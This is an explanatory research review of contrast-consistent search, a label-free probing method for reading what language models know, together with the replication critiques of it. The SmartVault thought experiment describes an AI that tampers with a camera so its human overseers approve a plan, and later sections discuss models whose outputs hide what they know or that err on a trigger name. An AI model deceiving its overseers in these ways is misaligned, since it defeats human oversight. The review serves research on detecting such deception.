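# Replication failures of contrast-consistent search, a method for finding what language models know without labels

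## What contrast-consistent search does and why it was invented

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for answering yes-or-no questions by reading the internal state of a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. CCS needs only example questions, whereas most methods that read a model's internal state also need the correct answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presented it as a first step towards finding what a language model knows, as distinct from what it says. Other researchers have since found similar accuracy in the original settings, but they dispute what that accuracy means.

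A model can know one thing and output another because of how developers train it. A model that learns by imitating human writing will pick up common misconceptions. Developers can instead reward a model for answers that human raters like, but then an error the raters miss gets as much reward as the truth. Burns and colleagues attribute this problem to the training objective rather than a lack of ability, so they doubt that larger models alone will fix it. A larger model may have a better idea of the right answer and still output the wrong one.

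### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

A year earlier, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) had named the general problem of getting a model to report what it knows even where people cannot check the answer. They called it eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, which is also the title of the paper they wrote for the Alignment Research Center, a group that works on the theory of making AI systems safe. They explain the problem with an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond.

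The core of the SmartVault is a predictor that takes a camera's recording so far and a sequence of actions the vault might carry out, and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions whose footage they would approve of. Many of the resulting plans are far too complicated for a person to follow. A plan might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. People would see a diamond in the footage and approve. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor would almost certainly need some internal trace of the tampering, but the people judging the plan have no access to it.

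The natural remedy is to add a reporter, a second output on the same network that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on easy situations, like those where a weak AI runs the vault and people can see everything that happens, and hope that it still answers correctly in hard ones.

Christiano and colleagues show why that hope may fail. Two different reporters would do perfectly on the easy questions. One, which they call the direct translator, translates the predictor's own representation of the situation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every position in space, the direct translator finds the position of the diamond and outputs "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack" accordingly. The other, the human simulator, outputs what a person who saw the footage and the list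 of actions would conclude. In easy situations people draw the right conclusion, so the two reporters give identical answers on all the training data, and nothing in training favors the honest direct translator. Their answers differ only when the footage is misleading, which is when people would want a reporter. If the people who write the training answers make occasional mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces them.

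Christiano and colleagues treat ELK as a worst-case problem. They reject a training strategy if anyone can describe a coherent world, however unlikely, in which it yields the human simulator. Burns and colleagues pursued the same goal less strictly, using experiments to see how far they could get with the models of the day. Nobody presented CCS as a solution to the worst-case version.

### Activations, probes and the limits of labels

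A language model breaks text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for every token, which is a list of numbers, often thousands long. These vectors are called the model's activations. Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can inspect them, but the individual numbers have no obvious meaning.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's activations while the model stays fixed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to run labelled texts through the model, save the activations from one layer, and fit a classifier that predicts the labels from those activations. Such probes now help to catch requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini, Google's language model. The simplest kind is the linear probe,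 which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the sum measures how far along that direction a text's activation lies.

Researchers used probing before they became interested in finding truth in models. Between 2016 and 2019, they used it heavily to test whether a layer's activations contained information such as sentence length or grammatical categories, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Barez, Wu and colleagues add that one has to think carefully about what to conclude from finding information in a network. A probe that recovers sentence length shows that sentence length can be computed from the activations, but the model may not use it.

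With labels for true and false statements, one can train a probe for truth in the same way. Burns and colleagues do this with logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a linear classifier to labelled data. They treat its accuracy as a supervised ceiling, the highest accuracy one could reasonably expect from a method without labels on the same activations. If a probe trained with labels cannot tell true statements from false ones, CCS cannot be expected to either. For CCS to work, according to Burns and colleagues, the model must be able to evaluate whether a statement is true, and must actually do so while it processes the text. They admit that it is unclear when both conditions hold.

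A labelled probe is fine for a question like "Are cats mammals?", but it may fail on questions where the model knows more than the people who write the labels. Their labels record what people believe, so a probe that fits them well may have found only that, which would make it another human simulator. Training on easy questions and hoping the probe works on hard ones is a strategy that Christiano and colleagues had already found inadequate, at least in the worst case. Burns and colleagues replace the labels with the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, which holds whether or not people can judge the answer. They assume that few features inside a language model other than truth are likely to obey this rule.

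### Contrast pairs and normalisation

CCS starts by writing out each question twice, once with each of two opposite answers. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts form a contrast pair, written x⁺ and x⁻. Any two answers work as long as exactly one is right. If the question is whether a film review is positive or negative, for example, the two texts end in "positive" and "negative". The model processes both texts, and CCS saves the activation at the last token of each, by default from the last layer.

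The two activations in a pair differ for two reasons. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. A text is false when either it ends in "Yes" or the right answer is "Yes", but not both. This kind of combination is called exclusive or (XOR). An XOR feature is on when exactly one of two other features is on. Only the difference in truth is of interest, but the difference in the last word is likely to be large and easy to find.

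Normalisation is meant to remove the effect of the final "Yes" or "No" on the activations. Burns and colleagues average the activations of all the texts that end in "Yes" and subtract this average from each of them, then do the same separately for the texts that end in "No". Suppose that, along one direction in the activations, ending in "Yes" adds 5 and ending in "No" subtracts 5, while being true adds 1 and being false subtracts 1. The "Yes" texts are then at 6 when true and 4 when false, and the "No" texts are at −4 when true and −6 when false. If the right answers are split evenly between yes and no, as in the balanced datasets that Burns and colleagues use, the two averages are 5 and −5. Subtracting them leaves every true text at 1 and every false text at −1, whichever word it ends in.

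In real activations, the subtraction removes only the average effect of the last word. If "Yes" affects the activation differently from one question to the next, some of that effect remains. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, a step they describe as less essential than the subtraction.

### The probe and its two losses

The probe is linear. It computes a score by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in a normalised activation and adding a constant. The sigmoid function then converts the score into a number between 0 and 1. The full formula is p(x) = σ(θᵀφ̃(x) + b), where φ̃(x) is the normalised activation of the text x, θ is the list of weights, b is the constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For example, a score of 0 becomes 0.5, 2.2 becomes about 0.9, and −1.4 becomes about 0.2. CCS treats p(x) as the probability that the text is true.

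This gives two probabilities for every pair, p⁺ for the text that ends in "Yes" and p⁻ for the text that ends in "No". CCS chooses θ and b to minimize the average of a loss over all the pairs, whereas an ordinary probe would choose them to make the probabilities match the labels. The loss is the sum of two terms, each of which measures how far the probabilities are from meeting a condition.

The consistency loss is [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]². If the answer is "Yes" with probability p⁺, it should be "No" with probability 1 − p⁺, and the loss measures how far the two outputs are from adding up to one. If this were the only loss, a probe could minimize it by outputting 0.5 for every text, which would be useless. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, point out that a linear probe without the constant b can reach this solution in two ways. Its weights can all be zero,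 or they can define a direction along which the training activations do not vary. Such directions are easy to find when there are fewer texts than numbers in an activation.

Burns and colleagues therefore add the confidence loss, min(p⁺, p⁻)², which is the square of the smaller of the two probabilities. It is zero only if the probe gives at least one of the two statements a probability of 0. On its own, this term also has a useless solution, a probe that outputs 0 for everything and so labels both "Yes" and "No" false on every question. Adding the two terms rules out both useless solutions, because the total is zero only if one text in each pair gets exactly 1 and the other exactly 0.

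If the probe gives p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 in the cats example, the two add up to 1.1 instead of 1, and the consistency loss is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01. The smaller probability is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total loss is 0.05. The table compares this pair with some others.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Averaged prediction for "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
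| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The rows for 0.5 and 0.4 are probes that ignore the text and always output the same number. For a constant output k, the loss is (2k − 1)² + k², which is smallest at k = 0.4, where it equals 0.20. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) uses 0.20 as a baseline. A probe whose average loss on new pairs is above 0.20 does worse, by the method's own standard, than one that ignores the text and always outputs 0.4.

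The formula also shows why normalisation matters. Without it, a probe could achieve zero loss on every pair, the lowest possible, by outputting 1 for every text that ends in "Yes" and 0 for every text that ends in "No". It would then answer "Yes" to every question.

Training is quick because the probe has only one weight for each number in the activation, plus the constant. Burns and colleagues start from random weights and adjust them in small steps to lower the loss, making 1,000 passes over the data. They do this ten times with different starting weights and keep the run with the lowest loss. They use no labels up to this point.

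### From probabilities to answers

A trained probe gives two estimates of the probability that the answer to a question is "Yes": p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The consistency loss brings these estimates closer together but does not force them to be equal, so CCS averages them, ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]. For the cats, the average is ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, which is above 0.5, so the answer is "Yes".

The method does not determine whether a high probability stands for truth or falsehood. Reversing the sign of every weight and of the constant b turns each probability p into 1 − p. The pair (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8), and the prediction falls from 0.85 to 0.15. The reversed probe sorts the questions into the same two groups with their names swapped, and it is just as consistent. A probe can therefore have a loss of zero whether it gets every question right or every question wrong.

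The last row of the table shows that the reversed pair has a slightly lower loss, 0.02 against 0.05. This is because the confidence term measures how close the outputs are to 0 but not how close they are to 1, and it has nothing to do with which statements are true. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) corrects the term by taking the smallest of the four numbers p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ before squaring. Both versions of the pair then have a loss of 0.02, and swapping truth and falsehood no longer changes the loss.

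Someone therefore has to decide which of the two groups counts as "true", a step that Farquhar and colleagues call truth-disambiguation. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues score the test questions both ways and keep the higher accuracy. Roger objects that this takes one bit of information from the test labels. One bit is very little, and a few easy questions with known answers could probably supply it. Still, the evaluation is not entirely free of labels. Keeping the higher accuracy also means that no probe can score below 50%, and a random probe will tend to score slightly above it.

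Burns and colleagues also describe a way to tell which group is true without the bit, though they do not use it in their evaluations. Suppose the probe puts two statements into different groups. One must be true and the other false, so "both of these hold" is false and "at least one of these holds" is true. The group where the probe puts "both of these hold" is therefore the group of false statements. This method requires a model that can handle "and" and "or" reliably.

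### Simpler methods and points of comparison

Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, divides CCS into constructing contrast pairs and searching for a direction with the special loss. This division is useful because one can keep the pairs and replace the search with a more ordinary method.

The simplest substitute is PCA on differences. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard technique for finding the direction along which a set of points varies most. For each pair, the method subtracts the normalised activation of the "No" text from that of the "Yes" text, then applies PCA to the differences. In the invented example above, the difference is 1 − (−1) = 2 when the right answer is "Yes" and −1 − 1 = −2 when it is "No". If truth is the main thing that still separates the two halves of a pair, the differences will vary mostly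 along the direction of truth, and the sign of each difference along that direction gives the answer. The method doesn't use a consistency loss, a confidence loss or repeated training from random starts.

Burns and colleagues, who introduced this variant, note that its dependence on scale is a weakness. A network could stretch its activations along one direction and shrink them again in the next layer without changing its behaviour, but the stretching would change the variance along that direction. They therefore try a second variant, bimodal salience search, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, one on each side of zero. It minimises the variance within the clusters divided by the variance of all the points, a ratio that stretching doesn't change.

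Farquhar and colleagues add k-means, a common method for sorting points into groups. It starts with two centres, assigns each difference to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of the differences assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Like CCS, all of these methods produce two unnamed groups and need truth-disambiguation afterwards.

Two further comparisons help to judge whether an accuracy figure is high or low. Zero-shot prompting uses the model's output rather than its activations, taking whichever answer the model gives the higher probability. Since models often lean towards one answer regardless of the question, Burns and colleagues prefer a calibrated version, in which they shift the threshold until half of the predictions fall on each side. The random probe is an untrained CCS probe with its initial random weights. Roger introduced it because choosing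 the better of two labellings raises the accuracy even of a probe that has learnt nothing, and because a random direction may happen to line up with the right answers if truth has a strong enough effect on the activations. The search's contribution to a CCS score is therefore only the amount by which the score exceeds the random probe's.

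## The original claim and its evidence

Burns and colleagues make three claims for contrast-consistent search (CCS), each of which could be true without the others. The first is that truth has consistency properties that few other features inside a language model share. The second is that a probe that searches for those properties can tell right answers from wrong ones without labels. The third is that what the probe finds is distinct from the model's output.

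High accuracy is direct evidence only that the method works without labels. A probe could also score well by finding another feature that correlates with correct answers, or by reading off the answer the model was about to output. Burns and colleagues therefore ran further experiments to rule out these explanations.

### Accuracy on ten datasets

The experiments cover six models released between 2019 and 2021, all far weaker than today's. GPT-J predicts the next word of a text. RoBERTa and DeBERTa learn by filling in hidden words. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 each have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output.

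In some of the ten datasets, the task is to judge whether a review is positive or negative, or to pick the topic of a news article. In others, it is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, how a story ends, or how to do an everyday physical task. Only a few of the questions are about facts like whether cats are mammals. For a film review, the "true" text is the one that ends in the right label.

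Burns and colleagues took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% of them and tested on the rest. Since a model's accuracy can depend heavily on how a question is worded, they used about nine wordings, called prompts, for each dataset. They normalised the activations for each prompt separately, then trained one probe per dataset on all its prompts. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged over datasets and prompts.

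| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

The average leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions, which makes its zero-shot score unfairly high. CCS still did poorly on T0, missing much of what a probe trained with labels could find in the same activations. Training one CCS probe on all ten datasets together raised accuracy on T0 to 84.8%, but made almost no difference to the average for the other models.

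The main result is that CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot prompting. With 3,800 different questions in the test sets, the standard error of each average is 0.8 points or less by the paper's estimate, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the lead. The lead depends more on the choice of models. T5 gained 12.7 points, and without it the average lead falls to less than two points. RoBERTa did worse with CCS than with calibrated zero-shot prompting.

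CCS was also less sensitive to prompt wording, though Burns and colleagues had not aimed for this. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts averaged 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot prompting.

CCS closed about a quarter of the accuracy gap between zero-shot prompting and a supervised probe. The rest of the gap is hard to interpret because a supervised probe can also learn how a dataset's makers distinguished its two answers. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore be unrelated to truth.

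An accuracy of 71% is too low to rely on in practice, and the method's inventors did not suggest otherwise. They were impressed that it did better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Before the experiments, Burns had not been sure that any method without labels could do so. Burns compared the task to sorting true statements from false ones using only recordings of people's brain activity, made while they listened to the statements.

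### Transfer and small training sets

A probe might score well on one dataset by learning something peculiar to it. To test this, Burns and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on all the others, including ones with different answer words. In most cases, it did about as well as a probe trained on the test dataset. Probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, slightly more than the 71.2% that CCS achieved without transfer. Burns and colleagues suggest that right and wrong answers differ more sharply in the activations when the task is easy, which would make easy datasets good for training.

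Burns and his co-authors conclude that models may represent truth the same way across tasks. The transfer results are good evidence that the direction CCS finds is not specific to one dataset, but weaker evidence that it represents truth, because any feature shared by right answers across the ten datasets would transfer equally well. One such feature is whether a typical person would give that answer, and Burns himself guessed that the models of the time represented roughly this and nothing closer to the truth. The transfer tests also required some unlabelled examples of each new task, because the researchers normalised each dataset's activations separately.

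CCS often needed very little data. Burns and colleagues trained it on 1, 2, 4 or more contrast pairs, using 32 random samples for each number. More pairs helped, but the probe sometimes did well with just one. Results varied widely between datasets. For this test, they used only the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy, and identifying that prompt requires labels.

The direction must be easy to find, since one contrast pair can be enough. Burns and colleagues take this as a sign that truth is a salient feature, meaning it accounts for much of the variation in the activations. PCA on differences supports this view, since it reached 69.2% accuracy without any consistency loss. Critics later used that result to argue that the loss contributes little.

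### Whether the probe only reads the output

CCS reads a model's last layer by default, but in T5 and UnifiedQA, Burns and colleagues got better results from layers in the middle. This is some evidence that the probe isn't just recovering the model's answer indirectly. If it were, the last layer should work best, because the model computes its output from that layer's activations.

Burns et al. also tested CCS where the model's output should be of little use. They took a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in hidden words and gave it texts with no words hidden, so its most likely output for each word was the word itself. They also moved the answer from the end of the text to the middle, so that each text first called the review positive or negative and then gave the review. CCS still read the activation at the last token, where the model's output relates to the end of the review rather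 than the label.

On Amazon reviews, CCS reached 93.7% accuracy in this set-up, while the best comparison constructed from the model's output at the same token reached 71.6%. The activations clearly held information that the output did not make easily available. However, the test covers only one model and one easy task, and the model was not giving wrong answers, since nobody had asked it for an answer at that point in the text. The claim that CCS can find what models know, "distinct from what they say", needs evidence from a case where a model knows the right answer but outputs a wrong one.

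### The misleading-prefix test

To make a model's answers differ from what it knows, Burns and colleagues put seven questions with absurd answers before each prompt. The answers included 10 years for human life expectancy in the United States and the moon for the location of the 1992 Olympics. A language model learns to continue text in the same style, so a run of wrong answers should make it more likely to produce another without changing what it knows.

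UnifiedQA behaved as the researchers had hoped. Its calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The paper's abstract accordingly presents CCS as staying accurate even when a model is prompted to give incorrect answers. The results for all six models are less clear.

| Model | Zero-shot without prefix | Zero-shot with prefix | CCS without prefix | CCS with prefix |
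|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 65.6 | 62.1 | 62.2 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 61.2 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 71.5 | 73.2 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 70.9 | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 75.0 |

The misleading prefix seriously misled only UnifiedQA. GPT-J and RoBERTa did better with it, and in DeBERTa, CCS lost 3.1 points while zero-shot prompting lost only 0.8. Testing CCS on a model that the prefix does not mislead cannot show that CCS resists misleading prompts, so that claim rests on UnifiedQA alone.

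Even for UnifiedQA, the result depends on whether CCS uses activations from the encoder or the decoder. The table shows the encoder results. When Burns and colleagues trained CCS on the decoder's activations, the prefix reduced its accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, close to the zero-shot result. They take this as evidence that activations further from the output are less affected by the model's upcoming output. That is plausible, but the encoder test also used a different setup. They gave the encoder the whole text, including the proposed answer, and left the decoder empty, so the model was not producing an answer to the question when they took those activations.

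It is also unclear whether the prefix made UnifiedQA imitate wrong answers. In a footnote, Burns and colleagues report that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, and they acknowledge that the prefix may lower accuracy because it is unlike the text the model was trained on. As evidence of imitation, they examined which words UnifiedQA rated most likely after a film review. "Positive" and "negative" came first without the prefix, but with it most of the likely words had nothing to do with the review, and many were numbers, like several of the answers in the prefix. The model was evidently copying something from the prefix, but not necessarily the wrongness of its answers. A model that had learned to answer wrongly would score below 50%, and UnifiedQA was still right 70.9% of the time.

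Better evidence for the underlying idea came from a later paper co-written by one of the same researchers, *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023). They showed models worked examples with either correct or incorrect answers, then decoded a prediction from each layer. Both kinds of example led to similar predictions in the early layers. The predictions diverged from a "critical layer" onwards, and accuracy after the incorrect examples fell from layer to layer. Components in the late layers that copy false answers from the examples may be part of the cause, since disabling them reduced the effect. These experiments did not use CCS, but they support the view that a model's middle layers can hold a better answer than the one it outputs.

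### Why probes and outputs disagree

When a probe is right more often than a model's output, one possible explanation is that the model knows the truth but outputs something else. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined this explanation question by question in *Cognitive Dissonance*. They used labels to train linear probes on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, then compared the probes' confidence with the outputs' confidence on three question-answering datasets.

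Liu and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a probe can outperform the model's output. In what they call confabulation, the model is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure. The probe does better because it is better calibrated, meaning that its confidence more closely matches its chance of being right. In heterogeneity, the probe and the output each do better on different questions, and the probe does better on more of them. Only the third case, in which the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong, looks like hidden knowledge. They call this case "deception", in quotation marks, and make no claim about intent.

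Such cases of "deception" were rare on two of the datasets, where the output was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse. On the third, CREAK, which consists of true and false factual claims, GPT-J's output was right 50.4% of the time and the probe 71.0%. "Deception" was fairly common there, but so were errors by the probe. Liu and colleagues used only one prompt per experiment and thought a better one would probably have changed the CREAK results a lot.

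On science exam questions, a weighted average of the probe and the model's output reached 90.5% accuracy for GPT-J, against 88.6% for the probe alone and 84.1% for the output alone. Adding the output should not have helped if the probe simply had access to better knowledge. Liu and colleagues conclude that probes and outputs are different ways of reaching a prediction, and that each has some information the other lacks.

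The probes also had an unfair advantage because they had been trained on many labelled examples of the task and the model had been given none. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on such examples, its output beat the probe by 6.9 points on the science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, while the probe was still 1.7 points ahead on the remaining dataset. Casper (2023), in a talk also called *Cognitive Dissonance*, attributed most of the probes' lead to this difference in training. Casper added that unpublished runs with a contrast-consistency objective had given the same result.

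This explanation applies less well to CCS, because CCS uses no labels. In Casper's unpublished runs, it was the retrained model that had the advantage of labels. Still, a four-point lead in average accuracy does not mean that the model knew the answers to an extra 4% of the questions without giving them.

A more recent experiment shows how knowledge can seem hidden when it is present in the output. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe trained with labels on the model's activations ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time. The output always favoured "YES" over "NO", but it did so more strongly for valid conclusions, and ranking by this strength was correct 89% of the time. Moving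 the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using the activations. In a model about 13 times larger, the probe ranked the conclusions hardly any better than the output did.

Burns and colleagues calibrated their zero-shot baseline to avoid overstating the advantage of contrast-consistent search (CCS). Calibration raised zero-shot accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%, slightly more than CCS added on top of that. Without calibration, the lead of CCS would have looked about twice as large.

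Other results suggest that some of a model's knowledge does not reach its output. *Inside-Out* (2025) measures a model's knowledge by how often it ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, and compares rankings based on output probabilities with rankings based on internal computations. The internal rankings showed 40% more factual knowledge on average, in relative terms. In some cases a model ranked the right answer first internally but never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Villuri and colleagues are wary of drawing conclusions from freely written answers, because in their tests ten surface features of the answer text predicted correctness at least as well as a probe. The amount of knowledge missing from a model's output seems to depend heavily on the task and on how carefully one reads the output.

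### Burns's hypotheses about larger models

The paper's experiments use only questions that people can answer. In December 2022, Burns argued that the approach might carry over to models that know more than any person, because a method without labels handles questions beyond human knowledge in the same way as easy ones. Success on easy questions would then be some evidence of success on hard ones.

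Contrast-consistent search can find truths that people don't know only if the model represents whether those statements are true. Burns thought a model probably would, or could be made to by changing the prompt or the training. Suppose someone gives a very capable model hard questions with correct answers that the model knows but people do not. To predict how the text continues, the model should infer that the writer gives correct answers, much as it infers the mood of a review to predict the next sentence. It would then need to keep track of what is true.

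A model that represents whether statements are true would presumably also represent what people would say, which obeys the same consistency rule, so CCS might find that feature instead. Burns answered that a model would have only a few "truth-like" features of this kind, a hypothesis that other researchers later tested. It is useful for a model to represent whether a statement is true and whether people would believe it, but much less useful to work out for every statement whether Bill Gates would believe it. Researchers could find these features one at a time by repeating a search like CCS and requiring each new direction to be uncorrelated with those already found.

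After that, someone would only have to pick the model's own belief from a short list. Burns guessed that this would take one to three bits of information, enough to choose among two to eight candidates. Even if it took ten bits, enough for 1,024 candidates, most of the problem would be solved. Questions too hard for people might supply the information without labels. On those questions, the feature for human opinion should be close to 50%, since people do not know the answer, while the feature for the model's belief should be close to 0% or 100%.

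The last step has trouble with cases like the SmartVault, where people who see the tampered footage are confident that the diamond is there. Confidence alone could not distinguish a feature that tracks human opinion from one that tracks the truth, because both would yield equally confident predictions. Burns presented the scheme as a rough sketch and expected some of its hypotheses to fail.

### The limits that the authors conceded

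Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on models that lie. They knew of no existing set-up for doing so, and used the misleading prefix as a substitute. They suggested testing in future whether CCS could detect lies, perhaps after some changes to make sure that it finds the truth rather than what the model says. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* later introduced a set of models for this purpose, trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Linear probes on the models' middle layers usually still gave the right answer. The paper's most successful probe used contrast pairs, as CCS does, but was trained with labels.

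The paper also acknowledges that CCS handles only questions with two clear-cut answers, that its probabilities need better calibration, and that it falls well short of the supervised ceiling. Burns was franker about its reliability, noting that it sometimes did no better than chance and seemed less dependable on models that predict the next word, for reasons nobody understood well. Most of today's language models predict the next word, but GPT-J was the only one of the six models in the experiments that did, and it had the lowest CCS accuracy.

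Burns also did not think the experiments had shown that language models have beliefs in any very meaningful sense, or that CCS could tell a model's beliefs from human opinion. There is now some behavioural evidence on whether models have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for 16 different judgements about each of 500 cases in each of three areas, including whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. From part of a model's answers they inferred a single number for each case, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked the cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but were much worse for weaker ones. Smolin and Wilder inferred these beliefs entirely from outputs, so their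 result does not show whether a belief corresponds to a direction in the activations that a probe could find.

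## The view that paired prompts explain the results

In May 2023, Emmons accepted the reported accuracy of contrast-consistent search (CCS) but argued that nearly all of it comes from the contrast pairs, because ordinary methods do almost as well with the same pairs. Many researchers had credited the method's success to its loss, which Burns and colleagues derived from the logic of truth.

If the search for consistency produces the high accuracy, the result supports the idea that truth has logical properties that one can search for. But if the accuracy comes from the paired prompts, it mainly shows that right and wrong answers to the same question produce noticeably different activations.

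### How close the simpler methods come

Emmons's evidence is a comparison from Burns and colleagues' own paper. In the version Emmons quotes, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, PCA on differences reached 69.2%, and bimodal salience search, the variant that looks for two tight clusters, reached 69.8%. The alternatives therefore had 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy. The current version, shown in the table, gives 70.1% and 70.2% for the alternatives and the same 71.2% for CCS.

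| Model | CCS | PCA on differences | Bimodal salience search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.1 | 65.7 | 63.6 |
| DeBERTa | 78.5 | 77.0 | 77.9 |
| GPT-J | 61.7 | 60.8 | 61.9 |
| T5 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 67.4 |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1 | 78.8 | 80.0 |
| Average of these five | 71.2 | 70.1 | 70.2 |
| T0 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 79.0 |

Ratios like 97% make the alternatives look better than they are, since guessing would already achieve 70% of CCS's accuracy. A more informative measure is how much of CCS's four-point lead over calibrated zero-shot prompting an alternative retains. PCA on differences leads that baseline by 2.9 points in the current version, but by only 2.0, half of CCS's lead, in the version Emmons used.

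The comparison between CCS and PCA should also include T0. Its inflated zero-shot score is no reason to exclude it when both probes use the same activations. With T0 included, CCS leads PCA by about three points instead of one. However, bimodal salience search did better than CCS on T0, so this result weakens the case for PCA more than it weakens Emmons's wider claim that the special loss is unnecessary.

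### What the pairs contribute

CCS and PCA on differences classify examples in the same way and differ only in how they choose the direction. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) derive the CCS decision rule in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*. CCS answers "Yes" when its averaged prediction is above 0.5, which happens exactly when p⁺ is greater than p⁻. Because the sigmoid always rises with the score and the constant b is the same in both scores, this condition reduces to θᵀ[φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)] > 0. So CCS subtracts one activation from the other and checks the sign of the result along its direction, as PCA on differences does.

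This rules out one explanation Emmons had considered for CCS's small lead over PCA, which was that CCS can adjust its threshold with a constant b and PCA cannot. The constant can influence which direction the training finds, but it has no effect on the answers once that direction is set.

Subtraction removes whatever the two texts have in common, including the topic, the style and the wording of the question. After normalisation, truth should be one of the main things left. Emmons compares this with *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, a 2016 paper in which Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted the vector representing one word from the vector representing the other, and applied PCA. The first component accounted for far more of the variation than any other, and the "she" minus "he" direction sorted other words by gender.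 Emmons warns that ten pairs are few and that the published plot shows only selected words. Burns and colleagues also note the resemblance, but add that the gender method requires knowing which word in each pair is female, while theirs works without knowing which answer in a contrast pair is right.

### PCA also rewards confidence and consistency

A short derivation, which Emmons credits to the researcher Nora Belrose, shows why consistency can still matter even though PCA on differences succeeds without a term for it.

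Take any direction, and let X be the score of a pair's "Yes" text along it and Y the score of its "No" text. PCA looks for the direction of length one along which the differences X − Y vary most. By definition, Var(X − Y) = E[(X − Y)²] − (E[X] − E[Y])², where E stands for the average over all pairs. Normalisation has made both E[X] and E[Y] zero, so the last part vanishes. Multiplying out the square leaves

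Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY].

The first two terms are large when scores are far from zero in either direction, which corresponds to confidence. The term −2E[XY] is large when X and Y tend to have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. In the first three rows of the table, every score is 1 or −1, with each value occurring half the time.

| Scores of the two texts | Confidence, E[X²] + E[Y²] | Consistency, −2E[XY] | Var(X − Y) |
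|---|---|---|---|
| Always opposite, ±1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Independent, ±1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Always identical, ±1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Independent, ±2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

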